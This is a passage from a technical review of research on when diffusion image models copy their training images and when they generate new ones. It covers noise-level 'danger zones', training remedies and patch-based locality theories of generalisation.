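Dodson and colleagues explain the middle band with two quantities that anyone can compute from the images alone, without a network.

The first is the largest weight in the exact denoiser's output, averaged over many noisy training images. When it is close to 1, the network's target is a single training image.

The second is coverage, the probability that a noisy version of an unseen image falls inside the shell of at least one training image. When coverage is high, what the network learned in the shells also applies to the noisy images it processes during sampling.

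Both depend on how far an image is from its nearest neighbour in the training set. Dodson and colleagues prove a bound showing that, with 1,000 images, an image has at least 95% of the weight for at least 95% of noise draws once σ falls below about a tenth of the distance to its nearest neighbour. In their sample of CIFAR-10 images, this threshold averaged σ = 2.25, which implies a typical nearest-neighbour distance of about 22. The measured average of the largest weight also reaches 95% near that noise level.

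The geometry of the shells gives a similar rule for coverage. By definition, a shell holds at least 98.7% of the noise, which in 3,072 dimensions puts its inner and outer surfaces at 53.1σ and 57.7σ from the training image. If an unseen image is a distance D from the training image, the same Pythagoras calculation as for two training images shows that its noisy version lies inside the outer surface when D is less than about 16σ. The noisy version of an unseen image 22 from its nearest training image therefore leaves the last shell when σ falls to about 1.4.

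As the noise falls, one training image dominates the score from about a tenth of the neighbour distance, but the shells still reach unseen images until about a sixteenth of it. Between these two noise levels, the network learns to return a single training image in the region that new samples have to pass through. Dodson and colleagues call this the danger zone.

| Noise | Largest weight | Coverage | Result for a trained network |
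|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | High | Learns a blend of many images |
| Danger zone | High | High | Learns to return single training images where new samples pass |
| Low | High | Low | Learns to return single training images only very close to them |

The zone has no sharp boundaries, because both curves change gradually and Dodson and colleagues set no cut-off for "high". For a set of 2,000 CIFAR-10 cars, the curves cross near σ = 1.9, and Dodson and colleagues place the zone between σ = 1 and σ = 5. The lower boundary also depends on the chosen shell thickness, since thinner shells lose unseen images sooner.

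The nearest image takes over at σ = 2.25 for 1,000 images, but Bertrand and colleagues earlier found near-perfect alignment with one image by σ = 4 for 50,000. This looks inconsistent, because takeover should happen at lower noise in a larger set. Averaging over images probably accounts for most of the difference. At σ = 4, an image whose nearest neighbour is 22 away typically outweighs that neighbour by more than 3 million to 1, but a few plain pictures with close neighbours lower the average. High alignment is also easier to reach at high noise, because the two directions being compared then consist largely of the same noise.

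At low noise, below about σ = 0.2 for CIFAR-10, the shells no longer touch. Dodson and colleagues show that if a network were trained only on points inside the shells, infinitely many functions would minimise the loss, because outputs between the shells would not affect it. The tails of real Gaussian noise make the exact solution unique, but they are too thin to constrain a network in practice.

The reason is different above σ = 8.4, where swapping the two networks changes nothing because they do nearly the same thing. Dodson and colleagues prove that, as σ grows, the exact denoiser approaches the denoiser for a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the data, with an error that shrinks like 1/σ². That denoiser is linear. Along a direction in which images have standard deviation s, it keeps a fraction s²/(s² + σ²) of the difference from the mean. When the noise is strong, only a few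 broad patterns survive, and 1,000 images are enough to estimate them.

### How long a path can follow the formula

Bertrand and colleagues studied this question using a network that does not copy. They had found that networks depart from the exact formula mainly near flow-matching time t = 0.15 and at the very end of the path, and they wanted to know which departure produces new images.

The hybrid model follows the exact formula from pure noise up to a time τ, then a trained network for the rest, so it is an ordinary model at τ = 0 and returns training images at τ = 1. It was run from the same 256 noise images for a range of τ. Novelty was measured as the LPIPS distance from each output to the nearest training image, which compares images by their features in an image-recognition network.

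On CIFAR-10, the hybrid's images were as original as the trained network's for τ up to 0.2. Above that, they moved closer to the training set, and from τ = 0.4 onwards they were almost the same as the images the exact formula produced alone. The pattern was similar on CelebA portraits at 64 × 64 pixels.

On this path σ = (1 − t)/t, so τ = 0.2 corresponds to σ = 4 and τ = 0.4 to σ = 1.5, assuming the usual pixel range of −1 to 1. If the pixels ran from 0 to 1, the values would be σ = 8 and σ = 3. Both windows, 1.5 to 4 and 3 to 8, lie inside the band where Dodson and colleagues' swap reversed the outcome. The 1.5 to 4 window also lies inside the range where their 1,000-image network copied most.

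A path can follow the formula to σ = 4, where one training image usually has nearly all the weight, and still end on a new picture, because it has barely moved towards that image by then. The linear denoiser gives a sense of how much of the image is settled. At σ = 4, it keeps 86% of a broad pattern with a spread of 10, such as overall brightness, but only 6% of a finer one with a spread of 1. At σ = 1.5, it keeps 98% and 31%. So at σ = 4 the noisy image fixes the rough distribution of light and colour, and a network that doesn't favour that training image can finish it in many ways. At σ = 1.5, any good denoiser would recover something close to the training image.

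The hybrid therefore measures when the noisy image contains enough information to determine the final picture. It doesn't measure when a network overfits, because the network in this experiment never copies on its own. It complements the swap, in which a network did the copying. Neither experiment used captions, and with guidance the final picture can be determined earlier.

### A marker of commitment on single paths

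*Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (Jaziri, Mundt and colleagues, 2026) defines a path as committed to copying, or inside a memorisation basin, if no series of small nudges, up to a fixed size at each remaining step, can keep it from ending as a copy. Once inside, the path cannot leave, because any nudges that let it escape later would also have let it escape from the earlier point.

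Testing this directly would take far too many runs, so the experiment used the network's slope, meaning how its output changes as the input moves in each direction, to look for a marker. The network was trained on 4,096 CelebA portraits. On every path, one direction suddenly became much steeper than all the others at some medium noise level, and the others caught up as the noise fell further. The effect was stronger on paths that ended in copies of training images.

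On sampling paths that ended in a copy, the change happened as the final output became largely settled. After that, small perturbations had much less effect, and even nudges designed to avoid a copy worked less and less well. The network's estimate of the clean image also moved towards the final output fastest around this point.

The slope formula for the exact solution may explain why a single direction should stand out. When only two candidates are left, all of the variance in that formula lies along the line between them, so the slope is steep in that direction. Once one candidate has nearly all the weight, the slope is about the same in every direction again. Jaziri and colleagues do not make this argument, but their signature looks like the result of a few images sharing the weight before one takes nearly all of it.

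Across training, the peak appeared between DDPM steps 200 and 400, or about σ = 0.7 to 2 on the usual schedule. It grew with the share of copies and moved to higher noise at later checkpoints. That shift would be expected if sampling settles on a training image earlier when the network fits the training set better, as happens with the exact formula.

### The case for low noise

Shah, Kalavasis and colleagues (2025), in *Does Generation Require Memorization?*, argue that a model needs to memorise only at low noise. They adapt a theory that Vitaly Feldman developed for classifiers. Large image collections contain many rare kinds of picture, and a training set often includes just one example of a kind. Nobody can tell from one photograph of an unusual dog breed whether the breed makes up a thousandth or a millionth of all pictures. If it is a thousandth, a model that fails to fit the photograph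 will do badly on a thousandth of new pictures.

Shah and colleagues turn this into a bound on the average error of a model at one noise level:

error ≥ error on images outside the training set + τ₁ × error on training images that are the only example of their kind

Here τ₁ is the average true frequency of a kind of image that appears exactly once in the training set. With n images and a long tail of rare kinds, τ₁ is at least of order 1/n, so a model that does not fit these single examples performs noticeably worse.

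Noise makes different kinds of image look the same. Two dog breeds that are distinct under light noise become indistinguishable under heavy noise. Once they merge, the combined kind is no longer rare, so τ₁ falls and a model gains little by fitting any one photograph. That is why Shah and colleagues consider memorisation unnecessary at high noise.

The theory gives an order and not a location. For kinds that are Gaussian clouds, their condition says that two of them stay separate while

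σ ≤ r √(C²/(4ε²) − 1)

where r is the spread within a kind, C measures how different the two kinds were before any noise, on a scale from 0 to 1, and ε is the difference below which they count as merged. With C = 1 and ε = 0.05, they stay separate until the noise is about ten times the spread within a kind. "Low noise" in this sense could easily include all of the middle band.

The other argument for low noise comes from training. Bonnaire and colleagues attribute the long delay before copying to the irregularity of the empirical score at low noise. They measured the split between training and held-out losses at a single noise level, t = 0.01 in Ornstein-Uhlenbeck time, or σ = 0.14. This is the lower edge of Dodson and colleagues' middle band. Below it, swapping the network made no difference.

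### Do the claims conflict?

These results mostly address different questions. Shah and colleagues' bound gives the conditions under which fitting individual images lowers the average error at a fixed noise level, and it doesn't involve sampling. Bonnaire and colleagues measured where a network has begun to treat its training images differently from unseen ones. The swap and the hybrid path locate the point at which a sample becomes committed to a training image. A network can fit its training images very closely at σ = 0.14 and still produce no copies, because the sampling paths that reach that noise level already contain new pictures.

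The noise levels also overlap more than the words "low" and "medium" suggest.

| Source | What was measured or changed | Noise level σ |
|---|---|---|
| Dodson and colleagues | Band in which the choice of network decides copying | 0.14 to 8.4 |
| Dodson and colleagues | Peak of copying in a single denoising step | 1.1 to 5.3 |
| Bertrand and colleagues | Loss of novelty on a path that follows the exact formula | 4 to 1.5 |
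| Jaziri and colleagues | Dominant direction in the network's slope (portraits) | about 0.7 to 2 |
| Bonnaire and colleagues | Split between training and held-out loss (portraits) | 0.14 |
| Shah and colleagues | Useful boundaries between their two kinds of training (portraits) | 0.4 to 4 |

Favero and colleagues showed that the time a network needs to learn the spike at one training image grows at least as fast as 1/σ as σ shrinks. If real networks follow this bound, they should fit individual images at σ = 1.4 at least ten times sooner than at σ = 0.14, and copying should begin while the network is still smooth at low noise. But Bonnaire and colleagues saw the training and test losses at σ = 0.14 split before the first copies appeared. Both results can hold if a slight preference for the training images is enough to split the losses, while copying needs a strong pull towards them at medium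 noise. Tracking the split at every noise level throughout training could test this.

### Training without the danger zone

If copying is decided at medium noise, a network that never trains there should copy less. Dodson and colleagues tested this by training on 2,000 CIFAR-10 car images and leaving out every noise level from 1 to 5, a range that usually accounts for about 15% of training draws. Sampling still passes through those levels, so the network, which takes the noise level as an input, has to interpolate from what it learned at lower and higher levels.

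They compared it with ordinary training and with an earlier remedy that adds 2,000 pictures of pure noise as a second class. After 40,000 training steps, they generated 1,024 images from each network.

| Training on 2,000 cars | Copies | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.8% | 3.72 |
| With a class of noise pictures | 9.0% | 2.58 |
| Without σ = 1 to 5 | 0.7% | 2.35 |

The network with the gap trained on low noise levels in the usual way, with clean images as targets, and still produced almost no copies. This is strong evidence against the idea that fitting at low noise causes copying. The network's better FID partly reflects the comparison set of 5,000 cars, against which a model that mostly repeats 2,000 of them scores worse. The test also doesn't show whether the gap would prevent copying in a much longer run.

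The same idea worked less cleanly on portraits. Dodson and colleagues trained on 1,024 greyscale CelebA images, following the set-up of Bonnaire and colleagues, and computed a danger zone of about σ = 0.55 to 1.3. This is lower than for CIFAR-10, probably because portraits resemble one another and have a third as many pixel values, so neighbouring images are closer together. They then tried nine gaps of different widths.

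| DDPM steps left out | Approximate σ | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 75.0% |
| 100 to 200 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 42.9% |
| 100 to 275 | 0.3 to 1.1 | 13.5% |
| 100 to 350 | 0.3 to 1.6 | 9.2% |

The widest gap doubled FID, from 13.09 to 26.74. Gaps in the middle of the range, such as steps 150 to 250, gave the best compromise between copying and quality. The widest gap may have hurt quality partly because DDPM training usually draws its steps uniformly, so that gap removes a quarter of all training, compared with 15% for the cars.

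The narrowest gap in the table covers mostly noise levels below the centre of the zone, yet it still reduced copying by more than 30 percentage points. Dodson and colleagues conclude that levels where the largest weight is high matter more than levels where coverage is high. So for portraits, part of the copying depends on noise levels that many people would call low.

### Replacing the targets at high noise

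Shah and colleagues keep every noise level but change the training data, only above a chosen boundary σₙ. There, they replace each training image with a single fixed noisy copy at level σₙ and train on that copy with further noise added. A corrected loss ensures that, with unlimited data, the network would still learn the true denoiser. With a finite training set, the best solution above σₙ leads to the stored noisy copies instead of the clean images.

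This protects the images because one fixed noisy copy provides only a single draw of noise. Ordinary training uses fresh noise every time, and averaging many noisy versions of a photograph recovers it. Shah and colleagues also argue that noise is hard for a network to memorise because it cannot be compressed.

The exact formulas alone would not prevent copying here, because below σₙ the exact empirical score still takes every path to a training image, wherever the path starts. The method can work only because trained networks don't follow the formula at low noise, as Dodson and colleagues' single-level test found. Shah and colleagues recognise the gap and conjecture that, given enough smoothness, joining the two parts will not produce copies.

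The method works well in practice on small training sets. The boundary was tuned to match the FID of ordinary training, and copying was measured by counting generated images whose similarity to a training image, in the features of the DINOv2 network, exceeded a strict threshold.

| Training set | FID, ordinary | FID, Shah and colleagues | Near-copies, ordinary | Near-copies, Shah and colleagues |
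|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 300 images | 25.1 | 23.9 | 56.6% | 9.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 10.5 | 10.4 | 43.4% | 26.3% |
| FFHQ portraits, 300 | 16.2 | 15.1 | 47.9% | 29.9% |
| FFHQ portraits, 1,000 | 12.3 | 11.3 | 33.9% | 7.5% |
| FFHQ portraits, 3,000 | 6.4 | 6.5 | 0.5% | 0.4% |

With 300 portraits, training only on noisy data at every noise level reduced near-copies further, to 10.6%, but raised FID to 27.9. Clean images at low noise therefore seem necessary for good detail, which supports the practical side of the paper's argument.

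The effect of moving the boundary fits the swap experiment well. With 300 portraits, boundaries from 0.4 to 4 gave good combinations of quality and novelty. At 10, the method behaved like ordinary training, much as swapping networks above σ = 8.4 had no effect. It did so at 0.1 too, because a copy with so little noise is practically the clean image. Shah and colleagues' high-noise part therefore includes much of Dodson and colleagues' medium band. Their results agree that a model can stop fitting individual images in that shared range, though the CelebA gaps suggest it still needs some training there to produce good pictures.

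When the training set is very small, copying occurs at higher noise levels. Given a picture with noise at σ = 8 or even σ = 17, a network trained on 300 portraits returned a sharp face, while one trained on 52,000 returned a blur. The collapse formula predicts a shift in this direction.

### Smoothing the weights

Another remedy changes the exact solution itself. Zhou, Zhang and Wright (2026), in *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models*, train the network on a target in which several neighbouring images share the weight. Their network doesn't receive the noise level as an input, and for that version the weight of a training image turns out to be proportional to

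(distance from x)^(−(d − 2)/T)

where T is a temperature that they choose. With T = 1 and d = 3,072, an image 1% further away than the nearest has about e⁻³⁰ of its weight. With T = 100 it has about three quarters. They raise T as the noise falls, in proportion to 1/σ, starting from a chosen threshold, and average over the 30 or 100 nearest neighbours.

Trained on pictures of 1,000 cats and 200 caracals (wild cats with long ears), an ordinary network reproduced its training pictures. The smoothed one drew animals that were not in the set, including a grey cat with a caracal's face and short ears. On CIFAR-10, smoothing worsened FID from 6.49 to about 8 when the neighbours were chosen by their features in an image-recognition network. Choosing them by pixel distance could raise it much further, to 50.8 with strong smoothing, because the average of pictures that are close in pixels may not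 look like a picture.

Zhou and colleagues show generated images beside their nearest training images but report no copying rate, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Sterling, Bugallo and Tirer (2026) measure copying in *Reducing Diffusion Model Memorization with Higher Order Langevin Dynamics*. They give each image extra variables that act like velocity and acceleration, and these filter out the score's rapid changes along the path before it affects the image. On greyscale CelebA and CIFAR-10, this delayed and reduced copying at a similar FID. Because the smoothing acts along the whole path, these results cannot show which noise levels matter.

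The weight-smoothing experiments cannot separate them either. Zhou and colleagues describe theirs as a change at low noise, but they tried thresholds from σ = 1 to 10, so the smoothed region includes some or all of the middle band. Removing the noise level from the network's input also changes training at every noise level. A cleaner test would smooth the weights only below about σ = 0.3 and count the copies. If Dodson and colleagues are right, the copying rate on CIFAR-10 would barely change.

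## How a network fits its training images and still draws new ones

A trained network can closely match the exact formula on the shells around its training images and still draw new images, because sampling paths soon leave those shells.

### Inside and outside the shells

*Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models*, by Kiwhan Song, Jaeyeon Kim and colleagues, compares the two regions on ImageNet. The networks are SiT models, transformers that work on compressed images and come in four sizes from S to XL. For each size, Song and colleagues computed the squared difference between the learned score and the empirical score, both at noisy training images and at the images that arise during sampling. In larger networks, the difference was smaller at noisy training images and larger at the images that arise during sampling.

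If networks drew new images only because they were too small to fit the formula, a larger network should fit it more closely everywhere. The same split appears when the training data come from a plain Gaussian, whose true score is a linear function that a network could in principle learn everywhere.

Inside the shells, the network fits closely enough to reproduce training images. Song and colleagues added noise to a training image and ran the XL network's sampler from there. Their time t runs from 0 for a clean image to 1 for pure noise, and whenever they started below t = 0.8, sampling returned the original image. If image and noise mix in the proportions 1 − t and t, as is usual for these networks, t = 0.8 means σ = 4, measured on the compressed images. The shells hardly overlap below that time, so one training image has nearly all the weight. A network can therefore learn that a single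 image dominates over most of the noise range and still not copy its training images.

They tracked where sampling goes instead by dividing the distance between a noisy image and a training image by the radius of the shell, so a ratio of 1 means the noisy image is on the shell. The ratio stays at 1 for noisy training images, but along sampling paths it starts near 1 and soon rises above it.

Some of that rise occurs because the picture is new, since noisy versions of unseen photographs also leave the shells as the noise falls. For a photograph a distance D from the nearest training image, the ratio is about √(1 + D²/(σ²d)), where d is the dimension. For a CIFAR-sized picture with D = 22, this is 1.08 at σ = 1 and 4.1 at σ = 0.1. Leaving the shells could therefore be a result of drawing a new picture rather than the cause.

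Another experiment by Song and colleagues tests the cause directly. In every run, they trained the network to match the exact formula for the same small set of ImageNet pictures, and varied only which noisy inputs it was trained on. When the inputs came from the small set itself, as in ordinary training, the network generated new images. When they came from a larger set that contained the small one, the share of copies rose as the larger set grew, whatever the architecture.

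All these runs have the same exact solution, so that solution cannot explain why their results differ. The extra inputs force the network to return one of the target pictures when given a noisy version of a quite different photograph, which amounts to teaching it to copy. The experiment shows that these networks had enough capacity to copy their small target set, and that ordinary training did not require them to do so.

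Class labels give a second sign of how much freedom the network has outside the shells. Many models use classifier-free guidance, which runs the network with and without a label and exaggerates the difference between the two outputs. On noisy training images, the exact scores with and without the label are almost identical at most noise levels, because the source image has nearly all the weight in both. But the learned scores differ clearly on sampling paths. The training targets barely contain this difference, so it must come from how the network extends the two solutions beyond the shells.

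Image quality seems to depend on that extension too. REPA, which trains a network's internal features to resemble those of a pretrained image encoder, improves FID substantially. Song and colleagues found that it hardly changes the score on noisy training images but changes it a lot on sampling paths. At the same training loss, networks with more convolution also reached a better FID than transformers, although transformers lower the loss more for the same amount of computing.

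### A loss that overfits

Since restoring a noisy training image does not prove memorisation, the test needs a comparison with images held out of training. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Diffusion Models Generalize but Not in the Way You Might Think*, made it with networks of the Karras design on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They denoised each noisy image in one step and computed

gap = (error on held-out images − error on training images) / error on training images

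The gap between held-out and training error was large at medium noise and fell sharply at lower and higher noise. It grew with longer training, larger networks and smaller datasets. At σ ≈ 1.67 the held-out error eventually began to rise while the training error kept falling, which is ordinary overfitting. So networks that generate good new images still have lower error on their training images than on others, and this happens in the same range of noise that Dodson and colleagues found determines whether a generated image is a copy.

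Kaiser and Kollmann explain the peak with a denoiser that knows the position of each training image only to within an error of size δ. Its output is

D_δ(x, σ) = (δ² x + σ² D(x, σ̃)) / (σ² + δ²), with σ̃ = √(σ² + δ²)

Here D is the exact denoiser. When σ is far below δ, the first term dominates and the output is nearly the input, whether or not x came from a training image. When σ is far above δ, the second term dominates, but the noise is so heavy that D returns a blend of many images. A gap can open only around σ = δ. If δ is large, no gap opens, because the formula uses a noise level σ̃ that never falls below δ, and no single image takes over at that level. A toy model of points on a circle in two dimensions reproduced the peak.

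Kaiser and Kollmann then checked whether the overfitting reaches finished samples, using the Fréchet distance (the calculation behind FID) on features from the DINOv2 network. When the network denoised real noisy images in one step, the gap in this distance between training and held-out images grew steadily during training. When it generated images from pure noise, the gap levelled off or shrank. The gap also stayed small when they stopped sampling early, at noise levels between about σ = 2.2 and 0.6, and used the denoiser's output directly. They conclude that sampling paths pass through noisy images unlike those on which the network overfits, though they do not know why this keeps the output new.

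This last piece of evidence is weaker than it looks. The one-step test compared denoised training images with the training set and denoised held-out images with the held-out set, while the sampling test compared one collection of generated images with both sets. The inequality that Marion and Wu use against FID applies to the second comparison, and it keeps the gap small even for a model that copies. Some of the apparent protection may therefore come from the change of metric. The gap for generated images also still grew with network size. A revision from October 2026, retitled *Beyond Sample Copying*, softens the original claim because it finds that the noisy images on sampling paths lean further towards the training set with longer training and larger networks.

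### Fitting every training point and ending elsewhere

In small cases, one can prove that a perfect fit does not force a path to end on a training point. Zeno, Manor and colleagues (2025), in *When Diffusion Models Memorize*, study a network with one hidden layer that returns the correct training point for every input within a distance ρ of it. Of the many networks that do this, they take the one with the smallest weights. Their training set is the origin plus points at right angles to one another, which is roughly how random points lie in high dimensions.

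This network treats each direction separately. Along the line from the origin to a training point y₁, its output is 0 near the origin and y₁ near the other end, and it rises linearly in between. An input near y₁ + y₂ therefore gives y₁ + y₂, which is not in the training set. At a fixed low noise level, the stable end points are the sums of all subsets of the training points, which form the corners of a box. With ten training points besides the origin, the box has 1,024 corners, and only 11 of them are training points.

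Because the noise falls during sampling, a path can also end on the surface of the box before it reaches a corner. When Zeno and colleagues trained such networks in 30 dimensions, sampling paths ended at training points somewhat more often than at other corners or on the surface. Copying became rarer as the number of training points increased.

Zeno and colleagues constrain their network only in a ball around each training point. Many functions meet this constraint but differ between the balls, and the preference for small weights leads to one that combines training points. Adding two photographs pixel by pixel gives only a double exposure, but Zeno and colleagues suggest that similar sums in the deeper layers of a large network could appear as new combinations of objects. Their proofs cover only the single-layer case.

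### Overfitting without copying, in theory

In *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026), Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues build a theory in which a model overfits its loss and still produces new samples. They cite Kaiser and Kollmann's experiment as the most striking case of this. They replace the network with a kernel method, as Favero and colleagues did, and let the number of training images grow in proportion to the dimension d. Training then passes through three phases.

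| Training time | Training loss | Output for an unseen noisy image | Error on unseen images | What sampling produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About d | Falling | An estimate from the main directions of variation | Lowest | New samples |
| A higher power of d | Near zero | The average image | V | New samples, in the range the proof covers |
| Longer than any power of d | At its minimum | The nearest training image | 2V | Training images |

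V is a constant set by the variance of the data and the noise level. Predicting the average image gives an error equal to the full variation of the data. Predicting a training image unrelated to the right answer doubles that error, as in the last row, because it adds the training image's own variation.

In the second phase, the learned score is a linear function plus a narrow bump at each training image. The bumps bring the training loss close to zero. In high dimension, a sampling path stays nearly perpendicular to every training image, so it misses all the bumps and follows only the linear part. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues prove this for training times up to a little less than d^(7/6), and expect it to hold for longer times.

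The theory separates overfitting from copying, which much of the literature treats as one thing, but the model that avoids copying here is a poor one. As it fits the bumps, it gradually loses the covariance it had learned. With this much data the kernel learns only means and covariances, so the model's samples are always Gaussian and it could never draw a face. The theory also puts overfitting and copying much further apart than experiments do. In Verma and colleagues' run on portraits, the first copy appeared after only about twice as many steps as overfitting did.

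### Noise in the training targets

These results explain how a path can miss the training images, but not why a network's output there looks like a photograph. In *Generalization Through Variance*, Vastola (2025) proposes that the randomness of training fills the gaps between images. The training target for a noisy image x is the arrow from x to the one image it came from. If x could have come from several images, its target varies from one training draw to the next, and only the average of these targets is the empirical score.

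In any direction, the variance of the target is C/σ⁴, where C is the same as in the formula for the slope of the score. This variance is zero when one image has all the weight and large halfway between images, where a network trained on a limited number of draws gets a noisy average. Vastola calculates that, averaged over many training runs, sampling with such a network resembles sampling with the exact score plus extra noise that is strongest between training images. This produces a distribution like the training set with its gaps filled in.

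For the models Vastola can solve, the size of the effect depends on the ratio of model features to training draws, and the effect disappears if that ratio goes to zero. He notes that the CIFAR-10 network of Karras and colleagues has about 56 million parameters and trained on 200 million draws, a ratio of roughly 0.3 if each parameter counts as one feature.

Bertrand and colleagues reply that the targets are hardly noisy in high dimension, since one CIFAR-10 image already has nearly all the weight by σ = 4. They repeated that measurement on Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet, at several resolutions, and found that the noisy and exact targets coincided earlier in sampling for larger images. Vastola illustrates target noise with two-dimensional examples, where the noise lasts much longer.

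They then removed the noise from the targets by training networks on the exact velocity from the formula. On CIFAR-10 and CelebA, these networks did about as well as ordinary ones, and sometimes better. This suggests that noisy targets are not the main reason networks draw new pictures, because training on exact targets should then have produced copies. Target noise may still shape what a model learns from low-dimensional data or from few training draws.

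In their view, the network draws new images because it fails to fit the formula. They trained a U-Net with 34 million parameters on between 10 and 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. With 10 images, it followed the exact velocity closely, and the fit became worse as the set grew. Once the set reached about 3,000 images, generated images were substantially farther from their nearest training image. The experiment shows at what set size the network departs from the formula, but not what it computes instead.

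### Matching patches instead of whole images

The most precise answer so far comes from *An Analytic Theory of Creativity in Convolutional Diffusion Models* (2025), by Mason Kamb and Surya Ganguli. A convolutional network computes each output pixel from a limited window of the input. Kamb and Ganguli derive the best possible denoiser under that restriction. For a pixel p with a window Ω around it, the output is

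Dₚ(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(p) yᵢ(p)

wᵢ(p) = exp(−‖x_Ω − yᵢ_Ω‖²/(2σ²)) / Σⱼ exp(−‖x_Ω − yⱼ_Ω‖²/(2σ²))

where yᵢ(p) is the value of training image i at that pixel, and x_Ω and yᵢ_Ω are the parts of the two images inside the window. This is the exact denoiser with one change. The distances cover only the window, so every pixel has its own set of weights.

At low noise, one training image still takes over each window, but it can be a different image for each window. The top left corner of a picture may come from the sky in one photograph and the bottom right from a wheel in another. The windows of neighbouring pixels overlap almost entirely, so neighbours usually follow the same image, and the result is a mosaic of training patches with fairly smooth joins. Sixteen separate patches, each from any of 50,000 images, allow about 10^75 combinations, though most wouldn't form a recognisable picture.

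A convolutional network also applies the same operation everywhere in the picture. Kamb and Ganguli therefore give a second version, in which a window can match a patch from any position in a training image. This breaks down near the border, where the window contains the edge of the picture, which reveals the window's position. Wide windows work best at high noise and narrow ones at low noise, so sampling settles the layout before the texture.

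The theory predicts that, given the same starting noise, the formula and a trained network will produce the same image. For small networks that use only convolution, the median r² between their images and the formula's was about 0.9, where r² is the share of the variation in pixel values that the formula accounts for. The formula has no trained weights and uses only the training images and the window sizes.

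### How wide a window can be

A window that covers the whole picture gives back the exact denoiser, which copies. Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026), in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, calculate where copying begins. Biroli and colleagues had found that the exact solution collapses when the noisy image contains ln N of information, enough to single out one of the N training images. Hunt and colleagues prove that the same rule holds for smaller windows. The weights at a pixel collapse onto one training image when its window contains more than ln N of information, and are shared among many images when it contains less. The proof assumes a large training set, a window with many pixels, and only mild conditions on the data.

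A rough calculation for CIFAR-sized images shows how the window has to shrink. If pixel values were independent with a standard deviation of 0.5, each would carry ½ ln(1 + 0.25/σ²) nats of information at noise level σ. Identifying one image among 50,000 takes a total of ln 50,000 ≈ 10.8 nats.

| Noise level σ | Information per pixel value | Width of the window at which one image takes over |
|---|---|---|
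| 5.9 | 0.0036 | 32 pixels (the whole image) |
| 4 | 0.0078 | about 22 |
| 2 | 0.030 | about 11 |
| 1 | 0.11 | about 6 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | about 3 |

Neighbouring pixels in photographs are similar, so each adds less information than this, and the true widths are larger. Hunt and colleagues prove that the Gaussian estimate is always a lower limit. They tested the collapse on CIFAR-10 and on small CelebA portraits with windows of 5 × 5 pixels, by computing how evenly the weights were spread as the noise changed. The spread followed the predicted curve, apart from the gap left by the Gaussian bound.

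In one of their examples, they added noise of σ = 1 to a training image and an unseen image, then denoised both with windows on either side of the limit. A window 7 pixels wide worked best. With a width of 5, the results were poor for both images. With 15, the formula restored the training image perfectly but did badly on the unseen one, because it returned what it had stored. The best width is generally close to the limit, just below the point where the denoiser starts copying training images.

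This would not help much if good denoising needed a wider window than the limit allows. Hunt and colleagues show that, as noise increases, the width needed for photographs and the limit grow at nearly the same rate. Photographs vary mostly in broad patterns and little in fine ones, following a power law. Noise is equally strong at every scale, so it hides the fine patterns first. A denoiser needs a window about as wide as the finest pattern that is still stronger than the noise, and for a perfectly scale-free image this width is proportional to σ. The limit is also proportional to σ, with a factor of √(ln N).

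Real photographs depart slightly from that ideal, by an exponent ε of around 0.1 to 0.3. The number of images needed then satisfies

ln N ∝ (image width)^ε

With ε = 0.2, doubling the width raises ln N by a factor of 1.15, so if 50,000 images are enough at one size, about 250,000 are enough at twice the width. To keep the exact whole-image denoiser collapsing at the same noise level, ln N has to grow in proportion to the number of pixels, so doubling the width would take 6 × 10^18 images. Local windows therefore remove most of the curse of dimensionality that Biroli and colleagues described.

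### Does locality come from the network or the photographs?

Matthew Niedoba and colleagues (2025) independently proposed the same kind of patch-based denoiser in *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*. Convolution is an obvious reason for a network to behave like one, but it can't be the only reason, because Hunt and colleagues found that the local formula also predicts the output of diffusion transformers, where attention connects every part of the picture to every other part from the first layer. They trained transformers and U-Nets with attention on CelebA, CIFAR-10 and two sets of small greyscale pictures, MNIST and FashionMNIST. The median r² peaked at about 0.85 to 0.93 after 10 to 30 passes through the data.

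Artem Lukoianov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* that locality comes from the photographs themselves. They take the size and shape of each window from the best linear denoiser, which depends only on the means and covariances of the training images. Once noise has hidden the fine patterns in a photograph, distant pixels are only weakly related, so this denoiser gives them almost no weight. Any network that learns to remove noise well will also mostly ignore them. Local models with these windows generate reasonable pictures, even though convolution isn't built into them.

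The evidence is consistent with both the images and the architecture favouring a local solution. The statistics of photographs make a local solution good, so even a transformer learns it early. Convolution builds it in, which may be why the small convolutional networks still matched the local formula at the end of training and why more convolution gave a better FID for the same loss in Song and colleagues' comparison. In the larger networks, the match declined slowly after its peak, so the formula describes what they learn first. Marion and Wu ask for such an account of what a network learns before it starts to copy. There is still no account of similar accuracy for later training. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that their models leave out other tendencies of real networks, such as a preference for linear functions.

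### Separate halves, same pictures

If a generated image depends on what photographs have in common, it shouldn't matter much which photographs the network saw. Zahra Kadkhodaie and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*. They trained networks on two non-overlapping parts of a dataset and started both from the same noise. Networks trained on small parts tended to reproduce their own training images, while those trained on moderately large parts generated nearly the same new picture.

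Hunt and colleagues repeated the test with a U-Net, a transformer and the local formula, each on two separate parts of a dataset. All six images were very similar, and the formula explains why. If many training patches share the weight in every window, their average is close to the average over all photographs, so either part of the dataset gives roughly the same result, but if one patch has all the weight, the result depends on which part contains it. Agreement between networks trained on separate parts is therefore strong evidence that neither is copying, and this test needs no threshold for what counts as a copy.

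Kadkhodaie and colleagues explain the networks' agreement differently. They argue that a trained denoiser shrinks noise along wave-like patterns that follow the contours of the image it is denoising, and that networks are biased towards such patterns. This need not conflict with the local account, since a pattern that follows a contour can also depend mostly on nearby pixels.

Dai and Gifford, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported in 2026 that removing any single image from a large training set often leaves a generated image unchanged. This is to be expected if a network can lose half of its training set and still draw the same picture. In contrast, each sample from the exact formula is one of the training images, so removing that image always changes the sample, unless the set contains a duplicate.

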